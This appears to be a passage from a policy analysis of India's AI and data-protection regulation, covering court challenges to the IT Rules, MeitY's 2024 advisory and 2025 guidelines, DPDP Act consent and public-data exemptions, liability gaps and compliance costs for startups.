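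The government argues that the two high courts have read the *Shreya Singhal* judgment in opposite ways. The Karnataka court relied on it to uphold the notice rule, and the Bombay court to strike down a 2023 amendment that barred users from posting anything about the central government that an official fact-checking unit had identified as false. The Tech Trace points out that the amendment concerns what people may post, while the notice rule concerns how platforms must remove it. The rulings may therefore be compatible. In September the Bombay court adjourned its cases indefinitely (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*), so agencies can keep sending notices in the meantime.

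The challenges to automated removal are before the Delhi High Court. LiveLaw filed one, and on 19 November the court asked the other side to respond. The Youth Congress filed another on 25 November, asking the court to strike down Rule 4(4). Meta opposed that petition on 3 December, arguing that the Youth Congress should first have used the complaints procedure in the IT Rules and that the dispute over the rule's validity was between the petitioner and the government (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027, shortly before state elections in which Congress expects to campaign heavily on Facebook and Instagram.

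## Rules for AI models and personal data

Kumar's only traceable statements on AI rules are his comments in Business Today and TechCrunch on the February 2026 amendments, which deal with what AI produces, not with the models themselves or the personal data used to train them. There is no traceable comment from him on MeitY's 2024 advisory about untested models, the use of personal data in training, the 2025 governance guidelines or the planned AI law.

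Kumar and Thanugonda's 2023 article is about online services, but some of its ideas could apply to AI models, notably matching duties to risk and sparing small firms. It would be a guess to say that either author wants the same scheme for AI developers.

### The March 2024 advisory

On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, MeitY told platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI models that were under-tested or unreliable. Platforms also had to label the output as possibly wrong and report to the ministry within 15 days. The previous month, Google's chatbot Gemini had generated a reply to a user stating that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, and Chandrasekhar had said the reply broke Indian law.

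It was hard to tell which models needed permission, because every language model makes mistakes and "unreliable" could cover all of them. The advisory included no test of reliability, no procedure for applying and no deadline for an answer. A developer that updated its model every week could not know whether each update needed a new application. Chandrasekhar said on 4 March that the requirement was meant for large platforms and not startups, but the text made no such exception. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that kept the labels but dropped the requirements to seek permission and to report.

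There is a reasonable case for checking a product before release. Governments do this with medicines because a recall comes too late for people a bad drug has already harmed. But drug regulators have trained staff and defined trials. MeitY had nothing comparable for AI in March 2024, and India did not announce its AI Safety Institute until January 2025.

The advisory's legal force was also doubtful, since it was neither a statute nor a formal rule. In August 2026, MeitY was considering a rule that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories. If MeitY adopts it, a permission requirement like the one of March 2024 could bind companies without another amendment to the IT Rules.

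### Consent and public data in AI training

The DPDP Act generally requires a company to get a person's consent before using their digital data, except for a short list of permitted uses such as medical emergencies. The company must state its purpose, and the consent covers only the data it needs for that purpose. If an online shop collected addresses to deliver parcels, that consent does not cover using them to train a model that predicts what customers will buy. The main duties become enforceable on 13 May 2027 (Chauhan, 2026, *DPDP Act And AI*), so companies have until then to bring their training data into compliance.

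Kawale and Aryan (2025), in *Training AI models using data may need a rethink*, report that companies will have to remove customers' data from training sets if the customers haven't consented, and that retraining a model may be costly. Industry experts told them that a company could instead delete the records from its repositories without making an already trained model less efficient. Deleting those records may not fully protect customers, though, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can repeat them later. The Act doesn't settle whether a trained model contains personal data that the company must erase.

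Data scraped from the web raises a different problem. Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act excludes personal data that the person concerned has made public, or that somebody else has published under a legal obligation. Suppose a developer's scraper finds three pages about a teacher in Nagpur who has diabetes:

- The teacher's own public blog post about living with the condition is outside the Act, so the developer can use it without consent.
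- A cousin's public post that mentions the diagnosis is covered by the Act, because the cousin is not the teacher and had no legal duty to publish it.
- A court judgment that records the diagnosis is outside the Act if the law required its publication.

A person can sort these pages in a minute, but a developer with billions of pages usually has no record of who published each fact or why, and no practical way to ask the teacher. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias* (2025) cites unnamed policy experts as saying that third parties publish much of the information used in AI development. If they are right, the exemption covers much less of the web than it first appears.

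The government has suggested a narrower reading of section 3(c)(ii)'s exemption for publicly available data. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* reports that ministers have told Parliament that organisations scraping public data must still comply with the Act's consent requirements. That position is hard to reconcile with the section's text, and a minister's answer cannot amend a statute. But a developer that relies on the text still risks a dispute with the government.

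The Act also exempts research if the researcher follows government standards and does not use the data to make decisions about particular people. A university could use this exemption to study how patients describe their symptoms. If it then licensed the resulting model to an insurer that used it to set a customer's premium, the exemption would be much harder to claim. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026) examine such mixed uses in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*. They reject the idea that the two exemptions together give blanket permission for AI training, and want Parliament to set clearer limits on large-scale use of public data.

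Their proposal seems better than either extreme. European law still protects personal data after it becomes public, but lets a company use it without consent if the company's legitimate interests outweigh the person's. Indian law has no such general balancing test, so the teacher loses all protection under the Act for the blog post, while the developer may need consent it cannot get for the cousin's.

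### The 2025 guidelines

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, rely on existing law and voluntary measures. An AI Governance Group and an expert committee oversee the strategy, and the AI Safety Institute does technical testing and safety research. MeitY's S. Krishnan said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

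The guidelines recommend "graded" liability, which would depend on what a company does, how risky the activity is and whether the company took proper care. This resembles Kumar and Thanugonda's plan for platforms, though there is no sign that one influenced the other. Graded liability is only a recommendation, so courts must still decide cases under existing law.

Relying on existing regulators has an advantage, because the central bank understands lending better than a new AI authority would. This approach works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which may give medical advice to one user and draft a contract for the next. In *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, Malhotra proposes judging the guidelines by whether they give citizens tangible protection and build public trust. By that standard, their voluntary parts are weak, because companies can ignore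 them without penalty.

### The move towards an AI law

The government changed its mind within a year. After Vaishnaw spoke about new legislation in June 2026, officials began consulting interested groups and working on a draft, IAPP reported in August. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month and called safety "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). The paper would also cover skills and ways to keep people from being left behind.

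Vaishnaw said the aim was a "techno-legal solution", a combination of regulation and technical tools, and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for AI's risks. Later that month he said those risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. It has attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 6 December 2026). It is therefore too early to say which companies a law would cover or who would enforce it.

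The delay also illustrates the best argument for waiting to regulate AI. Mehra (2023) warned in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a comprehensive law would quickly become outdated. If new models can delay a discussion paper, they could also make a statute that took years to pass outdated.

But waiting has a drawback, because Indian digital laws take so long to come into force. Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023, but its main duties will not be enforceable until almost four years later. On the same timetable, an AI law passed in early 2027 would start to bind companies in late 2030. Ajay Kumar (2024), who is not Rohit Kumar of TQH, argued in *Regulation.ai@India* that India should not delay comprehensive AI rules.

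A law can also stay useful for longer if it regulates decisions instead of technology. For example, a right to know why a lender refused a loan would make sense whether the lender used a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk.

Rohit Kumar's published views do not make clear whether he favors a dedicated AI law or leaving the rules to each sector's regulator. A preference for risk-based duties is compatible with both, since a dedicated law can sort systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, and regulators can set stricter rules for the riskiest systems in their sectors.

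### Gaps in existing law

Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Regime* (2026) argues that India's existing laws are already robust, and that they hold people who deploy an AI system responsible for foreseeable harm, including biased decisions, even if those people blame the algorithm. This is convincing where the harm is already a legal wrong. For example, cloning a voice to trick someone into sending money is fraud, and a court can rule on it without a definition of AI.

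Other harms are harder to fit in. Suppose a lender in Jaipur buys a loan-screening model from a developer in Bengaluru. The model has learned from old repayment records to mark down everyone from a few poor districts, including people who would repay. A rejected applicant has several possible remedies, none of them very good:

- India has no general law against discrimination by private companies.
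- Consumer law protects people who buy a service or agree to pay for one, which may leave out somebody the lender turned away.
- Under the DPDP Act, the applicant can ask what personal data the lender is using, but has no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Any fine goes to the government, not the applicant.
- The central bank could order the lender to change its practice. This is probably the most useful remedy, but it depends on the bank noticing the pattern.

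Intermediary law would not help either. The IT Rules' duties on synthetic content apply only to intermediaries, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* notes, and a lender screening its own applicants isn't acting as one. Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* objects more broadly that lawmakers designed this framework for platforms that host users' posts, not for companies whose product is an AI system. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer would struggle to qualify for section 79's safe harbour, which requires that an intermediary not choose or change what it transmits. But losing safe harbour would not by itself make the developer liable.

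These gaps justify new law, but perhaps not a single comprehensive one. Jain and Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, want AI legislation to focus on protecting workers and making India more resilient to geopolitical shocks, such as US restrictions on advanced models. Existing law does little for workers whose employer lawfully replaces their department with software, but Parliament could address that through labour law without defining AI. Indian law cannot make a foreign government allow the export of a model, so resilience probably depends more on computing capacity and domestic developers than on regulation.

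### Developers and deployers

In the loan case, the lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. The argument for making the deployer responsible is that it knows what the model is for, deals directly with the applicant and can overrule a bad decision. But it may have no access to the training data and no staff who could find the fault. The developer could correct the model for all its customers at once, but might not know that one of them was using it to assess loan applications.

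Indian law does not clearly divide responsibility between them, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026). The law firm also identifies problems with how the law defines a "product" and a "defect". The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 describes products in terms that suit physical goods, and it is unclear whether a model supplied over the internet is one. Even if it is, a model that predicts repayment correctly nine times out of ten may be working as its maker intended, so its errors may not make it defective.

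A sensible division of duties would follow what each company can control. The developer would test the model for bias and tell buyers what it is unsuitable for, and the lender would use it within those limits and check the results. The EU's AI Act divides duties for high-risk systems roughly this way.

Kumar and Thanugonda's plan would need changes before it could do the same, because it measured risk by active users, likelihood of harm and virality. The loan model might have only a dozen users, all bank employees, and its decisions cannot go viral, so it would score low on two of the three factors while turning away thousands of borrowers. A better measure for such systems would be how many people their decisions affect, and how seriously.

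### What early rules would cost Indian firms

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. If testing and paperwork cost 5 million rupees a year, a startup that earns 20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on them, while a company that earns 10 billion would spend 0.05%. Storyboard18 reports that policy analysts warn rigid data rules could make some new services commercially unviable, but it gives no estimate of how many or at what cost.

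Kumar and Thanugonda's exemption for small firms would spare the startup this expense, but it would also spare a three-person company whose model screens loans for a large bank. Parliament could reduce that problem by exempting small developers from paperwork only, or by making the bank pay for the tests.

The DPDP Act covers processing abroad if it is connected with offering goods or services to people in India, so foreign competitors with Indian customers have duties too. Enforcing those duties against a company with no Indian office would be harder, which could leave local firms at a disadvantage.

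Unclear rules also cost companies money. A startup that cannot tell whether its training data is lawful must pay for legal advice, discard data it could have used, or use the data and risk having to retrain its model later. A large company can more easily afford any of these. A short, clear rule on scraped data might therefore cost Indian startups less than the current uncertainty does, even if it prohibited some of what they do now.
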